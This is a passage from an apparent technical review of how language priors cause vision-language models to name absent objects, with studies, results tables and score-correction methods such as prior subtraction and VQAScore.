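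For this comparison, Rohrbach and colleagues took a captioning model that weights the regions of the image differently for each word, and removed its components one by one. The full model named absent objects in 10.8% of its captions. The rate was 14.2% without the weighting and 25.7% when the model received only an average of the regions' features. Across the five versions, errors resembled the image model's less and the language model's more as the rate of invented objects rose. Coarser visual input caused the largest increase in that rate, which suggests that errors can resemble a language model's because the captioning model gets too little information from the image.

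In the simplest version, errors early in training were closer to the language model's predictions, and later ones were closer to the image model's. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that models first learn to write fluently and only then to use the image. In a harder test, where the captions combined objects that had not appeared together in the training captions, errors resembled the image model's predictions less than in the ordinary test.

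### Objects that occur together in training captions

The models invented dining tables more often than any other object, frequently after the words "sitting" or "top". Some invented objects also went with particular objects in the picture, such as a laptop with a cat or a chair with a dog. The influence of text and image is hard to separate here, because objects that are common in captions are also common in photographs. "Dining table" was among the image model's top predictions for the broccoli picture, so if the caption had invented a table instead of a fork, the error could have scored high on both kinds of consistency.

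Later models also tend to invent common objects and objects that often accompany those in the picture. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that 42 to 55% of the objects four models invented were among the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 categories. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany one. If all categories were equally likely, ten would account for about 12.5%.

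In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked newer models about three objects per photograph. For a baseball scene, these were a bat, which was present, and a statue and a baseball cap, which were both absent, though the cap would have suited the scene. Accuracy on the plausible absent objects was 8.4 to 38.4 points lower than the average for the other two kinds. They attribute the drop to the models having learned which objects tend to appear together, since the models did well on the other objects.

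But ruling out a cap may require a closer look than ruling out a statue, because a helmet can resemble a cap. The vision encoder may also have learned which objects go together. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) reports severe object hallucination in every CLIP-type encoder tested, none of which generates text.

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2022), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, changed the co-occurrence statistics themselves. They gave two captioning models, UpDown and AoA, a list of the objects in the image as an extra input. They then trained the models further, replacing an object in about half of the captions and making the same change in the list. The replacements favoured combinations that had been rare so far. For example, "A person is playing with a dog" could become "A fork is playing with a dog", while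 the image stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of captions that named an absent object.

| Version | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| With a detector's object list | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| With the list and changed statistics | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| With a perfect object list | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| With a perfect list and changed statistics | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The detector's list accounts for 3.7 of UpDown's 4.2 points of improvement and 2.0 of AoA's 2.9. The list adds visual information without changing which objects appear together in the captions, so better visual information was enough to prevent most of these errors. Changing the co-occurrence statistics helped AoA more when the list was perfect.

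Even that gain may not come from weaker expectations about object pairs. The altered captions match the detector's list of objects but not the image, so training on them also teaches a model to rely on the list. When Biten and colleagues removed the visual features and left only the list, UpDown named absent objects in 35.8% of its captions before training on the altered captions and 20.2% after.

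### Filling a blank in a caption

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the prior separately for each caption. The researchers gave five vision-language models an image and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing ____ on the beach". In the image for this caption, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball, but a model may fill in "volleyball" because it is the more common beach game.

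They first had each model fill in the blank without the image. If ŵ is the word it chose and w* is the correct word, the strength of the prior is

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text}) + P(w^{*} \mid \text{text})}$$

For example, if "volleyball" had a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.15, the score would be 0.8. Annotators also determined how much of the relevant visual information the text already contained. For one picture, they listed five relevant facts, including a woman, a baby and a marker. The caption mentioned four, so its coverage was 0.8.

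Fang and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that used both numbers to predict whether a model would fill in the blank correctly with the image present. A negative weight means that higher values go with lower odds of a correct answer. They gave each model the same 2,839 items.

| Model | Weight of prior strength | Weight of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | −1.74 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | −1.91 | 2.21 |
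| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | −1.61 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5, 4B | −3.01 | 1.17 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5, 8B | −3.71 | 1.08 |

All five models made more errors when the prior was stronger. If the scores ran from 0.5 to 1 without rescaling, the odds of a correct answer would be about 55% lower with the strongest prior than with the weakest for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 84% lower for the larger OneVision model.

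However, the formula may exaggerate this relationship. When the text-only choice is already correct, ŵ and w* are the same word, so the score is 0.5 no matter how confident the model is. The set probably includes such items, because the same items are used for every model regardless of its text-only choices. The formula counts these items as having a weak prior even though the prior favours the right answer, so some of the negative weight may only reflect that these items are easy.

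To find where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues divided the task into four stages. They used yes-or-no questions to test the first three: recognising the object or activity, recognising who or what it belongs to, and rejecting the misleading alternative. The fourth is filling in the blank. They describe the stages as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that a network goes through them in order.

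They then took the cases in which the text-only choice was wrong and compared those where the model kept the wrong word after receiving the image with those where it corrected the word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models.

| Questions in the soccer example | Correct answer | Kept the wrong word | Corrected it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 81.8 | 91.6 | 9.8 |
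| Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes | 83.6 | 94.3 | 10.7 |
| Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No | 24.1 | 57.8 | 33.7 |

Even when the models kept the wrong word, they usually answered correctly that the right activity was in the picture. They differed most in how often they rejected the alternative. But a tendency to answer "yes" would raise accuracy on the first two rows and lower it on the third. The questions in the third row are also about the word the model had wrongly filled in. A model that mistook the women's game for volleyball would probably make the same mistake in both tasks, whether the mistake came from the text or the image.

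When a model answered all these questions correctly, it rarely made a mistake in the caption. Caption accuracy was 93 to 98% for priors below 0.99 and 90 to 96% for stronger ones. Every model was less accurate when the prior was stronger, but the largest difference, 7.8 points, is based on only 11 errors, one in 43 cases with weaker priors and ten in 99 with stronger ones.

Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing the facts. For "A man holding a ____ at the dinner table", a Qwen model given only the text favoured "corn" over the correct "baby" by about 270 to 1, and it still chose "corn" when also given the image. When "At the dinner table" came first, the text-only preference fell to about 8 to 1, and the model chose "baby" when given the image. Visual evidence that favoured "baby" by a ratio between these two would explain both answers. Fang and colleagues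 selected such pairs to show that this can happen, so the pairs don't show how often it does. Rewording may also change more than the prior.

### Position in the caption

Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that invented objects appeared late in captions, on average as the sixth word of about nine. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, studied much longer descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. At each word, they compared the model's probabilities with and without the image. The difference dropped sharply after the first fifth of the description, and invented objects were about ten times as frequent after that point as before it. They conclude that the model relies more on the language prior as the text gets longer.

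Position could also affect both measurements independently. A description usually starts with the most obvious objects, so those left for later may be harder to identify. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with attention in the same model. On average, the model attended more to the image when naming real objects than when inventing them. At the same position in the description, however, it usually attended to the image at least as much when inventing objects. The average was misleading because attention to the image falls as the description continues and invented objects tend to come later. When Zohrabi and colleagues also limited the comparison to the first mention of each object, most of the difference disappeared.

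Another test by Liu and colleagues is better evidence that the preceding text matters. They asked the model to name any element of the image in one word or phrase, and used the probability of each object's name as a score. A real object scored higher than an invented one 85% of the time, compared with 69% when the score was the probability of the same word within the description. The model therefore had visual information that the probabilities in the description reflected less clearly.

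### Errors that begin in weak visual evidence

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) blame the language model for most invented objects. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether certain objects were in a photograph and compared its answer probabilities with those of its language model given only the question. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged 0.11 for wrong answers and 0.28 for right ones. Wrong answers were closer to the text-only predictions, but this would also happen if the image provided too little evidence to change those predictions.

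Ren and colleagues also tested LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, on the questions LLaVA had answered incorrectly. CLIP was right on 83% of them, which they took as evidence that the encoder was not the main problem. But their precision and recall figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so most of LLaVA's errors were missed objects. Always answering "yes" would have been right almost as often as CLIP. When LLaVA had reported an object that was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time.

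Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used similar models and questions but reached the opposite conclusion, blaming the vision encoder and the connector. When they replaced the image with a list of its objects, LLaVA's language models answered at least 99.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 84 to 91% for LLaVA with the image. But a list is unambiguous, so this result shows only that the language models can follow clear evidence.

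The encoder may also contain more information than a simple test reveals. In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) used CLIP to pick the caption without invented objects from several candidates for each COCO image. CLIP's usual similarity score picked the right caption 22.6% of the time. Averaging that score with the similarity of each noun to the image raised this to 62.2%, without further training.

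In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) found little relationship between the prior and individual errors about attributes such as colour and material. They asked three models 3,597 questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether a denim jacket was leather, and repeated each question with a plain grey picture. The preference for "yes" with the grey picture correlated at only 0.07 to 0.18 with wrong answers. They report 0.76 to 0.84 for what they call the visual signal, but this is the preference for "yes" with the real image. That preference determines the answer, so a high correlation is built in.

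When the results were averaged for each word, the models' preference for "yes" with the grey picture was related to their error rate for colours (0.42) but not for materials (0.03). For rubber, paper and leather, the models did not favour "yes" with the grey picture but sometimes answered "yes" wrongly with the real one, so subtracting the prior can't correct those errors.

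## Subtracting the language prior from the score

When the language prior ranks a false caption first, simple arithmetic can sometimes correct the ranking. One scores the caption with the image as usual, estimates its prior by scoring it without the image, and subtracts part of the second logarithm from the first:

$$\text{corrected score} = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{image}) - \alpha \log P(\text{text})$$

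The correction strength α sets how much of the language prior to subtract. At α = 0 the score is unchanged, and at α = 1 only the image association remains. The model needs no further training, but each caption needs a second pass through the network. With OFA, Chung and colleagues measured 0.55 seconds per caption with the correction, compared with 0.27 without it.

### Where the correction strength comes from

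Lin and colleagues derive the formula from a mismatch between the captions a model learned from and those that are correct in a test. They assume that P(image | text) is the same in both. Pictures that go with "a white duck" look alike everywhere, but ducks may come up more often in one place than in the other. Applying Bayes' rule twice then gives

$$P_{\text{test}}(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{i}) \propto P(\mathbf{i} \mid \mathbf{t}) \, P_{\text{test}}(\mathbf{t}) \propto P_{\text{train}}(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{i}) \, \frac{P_{\text{test}}(\mathbf{t})}{P_{\text{train}}(\mathbf{t})}$$

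The model supplies the probability on the right, and the fraction says how much more common the caption is in the test than in training. Since the test distribution is usually unknown, Lin and colleagues assume that it is a flattened version of the training distribution:

$$P_{\text{test}}(\mathbf{t}) \propto P_{\text{train}}(\mathbf{t})^{1-\alpha}$$

Substituting this leaves the model's probability divided by P(text)^α, which is the corrected score before taking logarithms. If one caption is 10,000 times as common as another in training, an α of 0.5 means it is 100 times as common in the test.

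Lin and colleagues call the assumption about P(image | text) a strong one, and it would fail on a test of incongruous images. Ordinary photographs captioned "a living room with a sofa" very rarely show a sheep, but images with that caption in such a test might often show one. The flattening assumption can also be wrong. In ARO's word-order tests, shuffled captions appear only as wrong answers, so the correct captions are even more concentrated on fluent sentences than the training captions are. The derivation would then give an α of zero or below.

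The best α for a test also depends on the model's errors. Suppose the model exaggerates the prior, so that its probabilities contain an extra factor of P(text) to the power β. An estimate of the prior from the same model contains the exaggeration too. If a is the right strength for an accurate model, Lin and colleagues show that the right strength for this one is

$$\alpha = \frac{a + \beta}{1 + \beta}$$

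With a β of 0.5, some subtraction (α = 1/3) would help even if test and training captions had the same distribution.

When a is 1, however, the formula gives an α of 1 regardless of the exaggeration. a should be 1 for the random samples of BLIP's training data, where each caption belongs to one image and the candidates are otherwise unrelated. Yet the best α for these samples was between 0.54 and 0.84, depending on the sample size. Unlike the flattening or the exaggeration, errors in the estimated prior could explain why these values are below 1, because it makes sense to subtract less of an unreliable number.

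### Ways to estimate the prior

The most direct way to estimate the prior is to average the caption's probability over many training images. But most of a specific caption's average comes from a few matching images. The polar bear picture made its caption about 13,000 times as probable. If all of the caption's average probability came from such pictures, one image in 13,000 would show the scene. A random sample of 1,000 would then include no such picture more than nine times in ten, and the estimated prior would be far too low.

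Lin and colleagues mostly use random noise images instead. They adapted the idea from work on text-only models, which measured a model's preference among answers by giving it the empty prompt "N/A". With the best α for each setting, the text score on Winoground was 36.0% with three noise images, 32.2% with three training images and 35.2% with 1,000 training images. The best α rose from 0.71 with three training images to 0.96 with 1,000, as expected if a more reliable estimate deserves more weight.

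Noise worked much less well for choosing among the thousands of captions in COCO and Flickr30k. The table compares it with averaging each caption's score over all the test images, and shows the percentage of images for which BLIP chose a correct caption.

| Estimate of the prior | COCO, α = 1 | COCO, tuned α | Flickr30k, α = 1 | Flickr30k, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 19.7 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
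| Three noise pictures | 24.4 | 40.4 | 27.8 | 48.5 |
| All test images | 46.2 | 48.0 | 58.7 | 63.6 |

Dividing each score by the caption's average over the test images makes the results for any caption average exactly one, so no caption can score above average on every image. The average also includes the caption's own image, so it always covers the scene the caption describes. But this method needs the whole collection of images in advance, and it estimates how probable a caption is for that collection, not for the training data. That estimate is arguably more useful for matching captions to images within the collection.

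Chung and colleagues estimate the prior using a black picture, but "a dark night sky" would be a fair description of that picture. The estimated prior of such captions is therefore presumably too high, and subtracting it would penalise them even when the image is a real night sky. A noise image could have the same effect on captions about static or texture.

Ko and colleagues give the model the video but mask its tokens so that the text can't draw on them. This avoids suggesting any particular content, but a model that has rarely had to describe a video it can't see may behave unpredictably. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions* by hiding the image in half of the fine-tuning examples, so the model learned to predict captions without one. Their estimate comes closest to the definition of the prior, but it requires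 being able to train the model.

### Using a separate language model

One could also take the prior from a text-only language model, but it assigns different probabilities to captions than the captioning model does. On Crepe's negation test, where chance is 16.7%, BLIP given noise in place of the image ranked the true caption first 60.8% of the time. On the same captions, Flan-T5 did so 13.6% of the time and OPT 5.0%. Subtracting OPT's log-probability from BLIP's score would therefore correct for a bias that BLIP doesn't have.

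In *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025) show how much results can depend on this choice. They compared five human captions for each of 5,000 COCO images with one caption from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They computed each caption's average surprisal per word without the image, then measured how much this value varied within each group of five captions.

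The first model used to estimate the language prior was a simple one that predicts a word from the one or two words before it. It was trained on equal numbers of human and machine captions, excluding those for the image being scored. When this model used one preceding word, the variance was 5.20 for human captions and 2.17 for machine captions. With GPT-2, which was trained on general English text, the variance was 1.57 for human captions and 2.02 for machine captions. The first result suggests that people write more varied captions than models do, and the second suggests the opposite. Larger versions of GPT-2 gave results consistent with those of the smaller one.

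Ilinykh and Dobnik suggest that short, formulaic human captions are closer to GPT-2's norms than the models' long descriptions, which averaged 39 words compared with 10 for the human captions. They measured variety, not how well captions match images, so the reversal doesn't show how poorly a correction based on GPT-2 would work. But such a correction would have the same problem, because a phrase like "a close up of" is much more common in captions than in other English. Subtracting GPT-2's estimate would leave part of that phrase's advantage in the score.

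### Gains and losses with BLIP

The effect of subtraction depends heavily on the test. All numbers in the table are percentages for BLIP's likelihood, and the chance level differs between rows. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each to be matched with one of 1,000 labels.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 1 | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| EqBen, text score | 9.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
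| ImageNet | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 90.8 | 77.8 | 92.8 |
| ARO, relations | 89.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| ARO, Flickr word order | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| Crepe, changed words | 73.2 | 20.6 | 73.3 |

On ARO's shuffled Flickr captions, full subtraction more than halves accuracy, because the prior had reliably favored the one fluent sentence. This loss isn't evidence against the method as a measure of image association. On ARO's relation captions, the corrected score of 68.1% may even be more informative than the uncorrected 89.1%. BLIP scores 87.6% on these captions when noise replaces the image, so the uncorrected score is little evidence that it uses the image. The corrected score is still well above the 50% expected by chance, after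 subtraction has removed most of the correct caption's advantage in wording.

Partial subtraction works better than full subtraction on SugarCrepe. The true caption is still the more probable sentence in 71 to 77% of pairs, so subtracting the prior fully discards a useful clue. Subtracting less of it can correct the pairs in which the prior narrowly favoured the false caption, while leaving most of the other rankings unchanged. On the additions, this removed about 70% of the errors.

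BLIP's text score on EqBen stays below the 25% expected by chance even after full subtraction. BLIP apparently still prefers the same caption for both images in many sets, possibly because the images are nearly identical frames of the same scene. Subtraction removes how probable a caption is across all images, but "holding a dish" may also be more probable than "touching a dish" for kitchens in particular. Subtraction doesn't remove this preference because it is part of the association between image and caption.

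The method also helps LLaVA-1.5, a newer model. Lin and colleagues estimated the model's prior from a single noise image and subtracted it in full, which raised the text score from 36.3% to 44.3% on Winoground and from 25.7% to 42.9% on EqBen. As expected, the image scores didn't change.

Even after the language prior is subtracted, BLIP's likelihood is worse than its matching score at finding captions in large collections. On COCO, the matching score finds a correct caption for 71.9% of images, compared with 48.0% for the best corrected likelihood. On 5,000 training pairs, the matching score reaches 79.8% and the corrected likelihood 54.1%.

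### Why rare captions become overrated

Full subtraction makes it easier for rare captions to score highly, but it also makes their scores more sensitive to errors in the estimated prior. Suppose we add a false caption about a goat to the invented example of the sheep in the living room. Its true log prior is −20, but the estimate from the noise picture is −23.

| Caption | True? | Estimated prior | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
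|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living room with a sofa | yes | −11 | −6 | −0.5 | +5 |
| A sheep in a living room | yes | −18 | −10 | −1 | +8 |
| A dog in a living room | no | −12 | −9 | −3 | +3 |
| A goat in a living room | no | −23 | −14 | −2.5 | +9 |

Without subtraction, the dog caption scores higher than the sheep caption. With full subtraction, the goat caption ranks first, but only because its estimated prior is too low. With an α of 0.5, both true captions rank above both false ones because only half of that error enters the score.

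With thousands of candidates, some are likely to have an estimated prior that is much too low, and choosing the highest score favours them. This may be why estimating the prior from noise images and subtracting it in full gave worse results on Flickr30k than subtracting nothing. The best α on that dataset was 0.43 with noise images and 0.72 with the average over test images, so the less reliable estimate again received less weight.

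Subtracting only part of the language prior is equivalent to using PMI^k, a measure that reduces the tendency of pointwise mutual information to overrate rare associations. PMI^k raises the joint probability of text and image to the power k, where k = 1/α.

To choose α, Lin and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on separate examples. For Winoground, they tuned on half of the dataset and tested on the other half, repeating the split ten times. For COCO and Flickr30k they used the official validation images, and for ImageNet one labelled image per class. Tuning therefore requires examples with known correct answers from the same kind of test. The chosen values ranged from 0.67 for ImageNet to 0.99 for EqBen. Because α depends on the combination of model, captions and prior estimate, it doesn't measure how strongly a model relies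 on language.

### Counting and gender

MASS, the score of Chung and colleagues, applies full subtraction to each token and averages the differences:

$$\text{MASS}(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{i}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big[ \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, \mathbf{i}) - \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, \text{black picture}) \big]$$

This score is the image association of the whole caption, divided by the caption's length. The uncorrected score averages probabilities rather than logarithms, so comparing the two scores mixes the effect of subtracting the prior with the effect of switching to logarithms. The counting tests from VALSE limit this problem, because most of their caption pairs differ mainly in one number. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which OFA's score was higher for the true caption.

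| Counting set | Token likelihood | Matching score | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 65.4 | 66.8 | 70.0 |
| Small numbers | 71.1 | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.8 | 72.0 | 76.7 |

MASS outperformed token likelihood on all three sets, with the largest gain on the adversarial set, where the true numbers are large and the false ones small and common. A correction that simply favoured large numbers would also do well there, an objection the grey-fruit experiment couldn't rule out, but it should do worse on the balanced set. Since MASS improved on that set too, the subtraction appears to have revealed information about the image that the prior had hidden.

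Chung and colleagues also tested for gender bias in the captions chosen for COCO photographs. For each photograph, they counted the top-ranked captions with masculine and feminine words, and divided the difference by the total. Over the five highest-ranked captions, the average bias towards masculine captions was 12.4% with token likelihood and 9.9% with MASS. For a photograph of three women skiing, token likelihood ranked captions about "a group of people" higher, while MASS ranked captions about three women or ladies higher.

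The reduction in bias probably reflects a better match with the photographs, since the share of photographs whose top-ranked caption was correct rose from 33.4% to 57.3%. However, CLIP's similarity score gave almost the same result, with 56.9% correct and a bias of 11.4%. Zero bias isn't necessarily the right target, because if more of the photographs show men, a system that always described them correctly would still choose more masculine captions. In the reverse task of finding photographs for gender-neutral captions, the subtraction can't affect the ranking, so those results don't measure its effect.

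On Winoground, MASS raised OFA's text score from 26.8% to 32.0% but lowered one BLIP-2 version's from 23.3% to 22.8%. OFA gained mostly on sets without special difficulties, where its text score rose from 27.9% to 38.4%. On the 56 sets with an unusual image, its text score fell from 30.4% to 25.0%, and a smaller OFA's fell from 35.7% to 28.6%. These drops amount to three and four sets, too few to conclude that subtraction hurts performance on unusual images, but they don't support the natural expectation that subtraction would help most on those sets.

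### Choosing a text for a video

The largest gains come from video. Ko and colleagues applied the correction to their fine-tuned version of VideoChat-Flash, with strengths of 0.8 to 1.0. The table shows the percentage of videos for which the right text ranked first. In the last column, the score is the uncorrected probability of the video's features given the text.

| Dataset | P(text \| video) | Corrected | P(video \| text) |
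|---|---|---|---|
| DiDeMo | 23.7 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| ActivityNet | 18.2 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| LSMDC | 10.7 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| MSRVTT | 14.2 | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The last column offers a check on the method. For a fixed video, Bayes' rule implies that P(video | text) must rank texts in the same order as P(text | video) divided by P(text). A model with consistent probabilities would therefore get the same result in the last two columns, apart from the small difference between full and nearly full subtraction. The results are almost equal on two datasets and differ by 8 to 14 points on the other two, so at least one set of estimates is inaccurate there. Combining the corrected score with P(video | text) did better than either alone on all four datasets, reaching 76.7% on DiDeMo, for example.

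The prior that this correction removes partly reflects the text's length. Ko and colleagues report that longer texts have higher priors, with a correlation of 0.97. A total log-probability can only fall as a text gets longer, so their scores must be averages per token. In DiDeMo, each text joins several captions of the same video, so words often recur and raise the average. So some of the 50-point gain probably comes from undoing this effect of averaging rather than from removing a preference for common statements.

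Subtracting the video's prior when choosing a video for a text helped very little. The best subtraction strengths were 0 to 0.2, and the largest gain was 1.5 points.

### Measuring which words depend on the image

For a single word, the full subtraction equals the drop in surprisal when the model receives the image. Haley and colleagues call this drop the word's groundedness. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* builds on their data, which cover 213,677 image-caption pairs in 30 languages.

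The text-only scorer for these data is PaliGemma's own language model, trained further on the same captions, so a difference in surprisal should come mainly from the image and not from one model being more familiar with the style of captions. An experiment by Pushpita and Levy (2024), cited in the information-density study, also supports this kind of measure. Drops in surprisal calculated with four vision-language models predicted how long people took to read words after seeing an image.

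The image tends to lower the highest surprisals most, so surprisal became more even within captions in almost every language. In the captions where it became less even, proper nouns, numerals and adjectives contributed most. These words typically had higher surprisal with the image than without it, even though the captions were written for those images. For such words, subtracting the prior gives a negative association with the image. The model may have recognised the object but not its attributes, and changing α cannot supply the missing information.

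A word can be related to the image even if its surprisal drops only slightly. In the polar bear caption, the association of "bear" is only 0.07 because "polar" has already made it nearly certain. The chain rule assigns information to whichever word conveys it first, so a word's association depends on word order as well as the image.

Earlier sentences can replace the image as a source of information in the same way. The information-density study also used Gemma 3 to score illustrated stories in 13 languages. Preceding text evened out the surprisal more than the accompanying picture did, and the results with and without pictures converged as the stories went on. So when the probabilities with and without the image converge in a long description, the reason may be that the text has already stated what the image shows, rather than that the model has stopped using the image.

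### Subtraction while generating a caption

The same correction can guide which words a model writes. Kornblith and colleagues use a method called classifier-free guidance, which adds a multiple γ of each possible next token's association to its log-probability without the image. When γ is 1, the model writes as usual. Because they always pick the highest-scoring token, multiplying all scores by the same number changes nothing, and dividing by γ gives the familiar formula with

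$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

A γ of 2 thus corresponds to an α of 0.5. At this setting, captions became more specific, with "birds" turning into "crested cranes". CLIP could identify the right COCO image from the generated caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%. But the captions' score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, fell from 126.1 to 78.6, partly because the human captions it uses as the standard are plain. At a γ of 3, the captions also repeated words and were clearly less grammatical, because the prior that causes some false statements also keeps sentences well formed.

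A milder correction doesn't have to lower a caption's similarity to the references. When Ko and colleagues used theirs to generate captions with LLaVA-OneVision, the model's CIDEr score on COCO rose slightly, from 140.5 to 142.1. With another model, their correction replaced a false description of a girl peeling an apple with a correct one about potatoes.

Kornblith and colleagues also replaced the prior instead of weakening it. They divided out most of the captioning model's prior and multiplied by the probability from a separate language model that had been shown 20 COCO captions. This follows Lin and colleagues' derivation but uses an estimate of the test captions' distribution in place of the flattened one. It raised the CIDEr score of a captioning model trained only on web data from 21.8 to 57.4. VLIS similarly uses a vision-language model's image-text association to adjust the word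 probabilities of a text-only model.

### Asking whether the caption is true

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues recommend as a successor to their own method, puts the caption into a question about whether the image shows it and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Because the caption is part of the input and its words are not scored, unusual wording and length no longer lower the score directly.

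A prior remains, but it is now a prior about the answer. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "yes" for a caption **t** and an image **i** are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{t}, \mathbf{i})}{P(\text{no} \mid \mathbf{t}, \mathbf{i})} = \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{t})}{P(\text{no} \mid \mathbf{t})} + \log \frac{P(\mathbf{i} \mid \mathbf{t}, \text{yes})}{P(\mathbf{i} \mid \mathbf{t}, \text{no})}$$

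The first term on the right is the model's tendency to answer "yes" before it receives the image. If this tendency is the same for all captions, it can't affect their ranking. But if it is stronger for a dog in a living room than for a sheep in one, the more plausible caption again has an advantage. The tests with grey pictures and with unexpected objects indicate that such tendencies exist, although they contributed little to the errors for some attributes.

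The remaining prior seems to reduce accuracy much less than the prior of a whole caption. Ko and colleagues used the same video model to judge whether each video matched a text, and ranked the texts by the model's score for the answer "True". With 16 candidates per video, this put the right text first for 79.7% of DiDeMo's videos without any subtraction. Their method, which combines the corrected likelihood with P(video | text), reached 82.8%. It led by 1.0 to 3.7 points on the other three datasets.

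Subtraction can still help with short answers. For one video, Ko and colleagues asked VideoChat2 what happened before the person opened the door. The model chose "Opened the door", which repeats the question, both with and without the video. After they subtracted the text-only preference, it chose the correct answer, that the person took a book. Across the 20 kinds of question in that video test, the correction raised the accuracy of three models by 1.3 to 2.2 points.

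## Editing the image and the network to see what moves the answer

Subtracting the language prior can correct an answer without showing how the model arrived at it. Correlations between priors and errors don't show that the priors cause the errors, because captions with strong priors may also come with pictures that are hard to interpret. An intervention avoids this problem by changing only one thing, such as the colour of an object or the output of one part of the network, so if the model's preference between two answers shifts, that change caused it.

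### Measuring which answer wins

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) reports the largest set of such experiments. It tests eleven open models on 2,320 conflicts, each an image with an unfinished sentence or a question whose expected answer is wrong for that image. The conflicts include 600 from ViLP and 1,220 from Visual CounterFact, which shows objects in unusual colours or sizes. The other 500 pair strange images from WHOOPS! with sentences that GPT-4o wrote for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). One of these sentences is "The wolf is howling at the", paired with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. With the picture, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%.

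Vankadaru and DuTell define the margin as the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the expected answer, where a logit is the raw score the network computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the log-probabilities, so the margin in the wolf example is about 0.4. The margin is positive when the model favors the image's answer and negative when it favors the expected one. For answers of several tokens, they computed the margin from the first token but used the summed log-probability of the whole answer to decide which answer the model favored. The strength of the prior is the expected answer's lead over the image's answer when the model receives no image.

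A conflict counted for a given model only if the model chose the expected answer without the image. This left 391 to 425 WHOOPS conflicts per model. In 64 to 82% of these, the model chose the answer that matched the image when it was shown, so the image must have changed the choice. The remaining 18 to 36% are cases of prior override, though some may have started with a failure to recognise the object.

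### Image clarity and prior strength

To find out what tips the balance, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise in several steps, then fitted a logistic regression for each model:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here π is the strength of the prior and τ is the clarity of the image. For a blur of radius σ, τ is 1/(1 + σ²), so a sharp image has a τ of 1. For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. A blur of radius 8 cuts the odds that the image wins to about 27% of their former value, which would lower a win rate of 73% to about 43%. Strengthening the prior by almost 6 logits would have the same effect.

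Both weights were clearly above zero on ten of the eleven models. For Gemma-3, the weight for the prior was too uncertain to tell. In most fits, blurring lowered the odds by a similar factor whether the prior was weak or strong. Fang and colleagues had also found more errors where the prior was stronger, but they compared different captions. Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the prior for the same item by adding a few words before the sentence. On the three LLaVA-type models they tested this way, the answers shifted in the predicted direction.

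The clarity effect almost disappeared on three models when the researchers blurred the full-size image, because these models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur. When the researchers blurred the image at its final size instead, *a* increased from around zero to between 0.31 and 0.33. Without this step, researchers could wrongly conclude that a model ignores image quality.

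The two factors predict individual outcomes poorly. On items left out of the fit, they explain only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. Visual evidence may matter more than this suggests, because τ describes only the blur or noise that the researchers added. It has the same value for a large eagle in plain view and a small one half hidden by a sail, and such differences probably account for much of the unexplained deviance.

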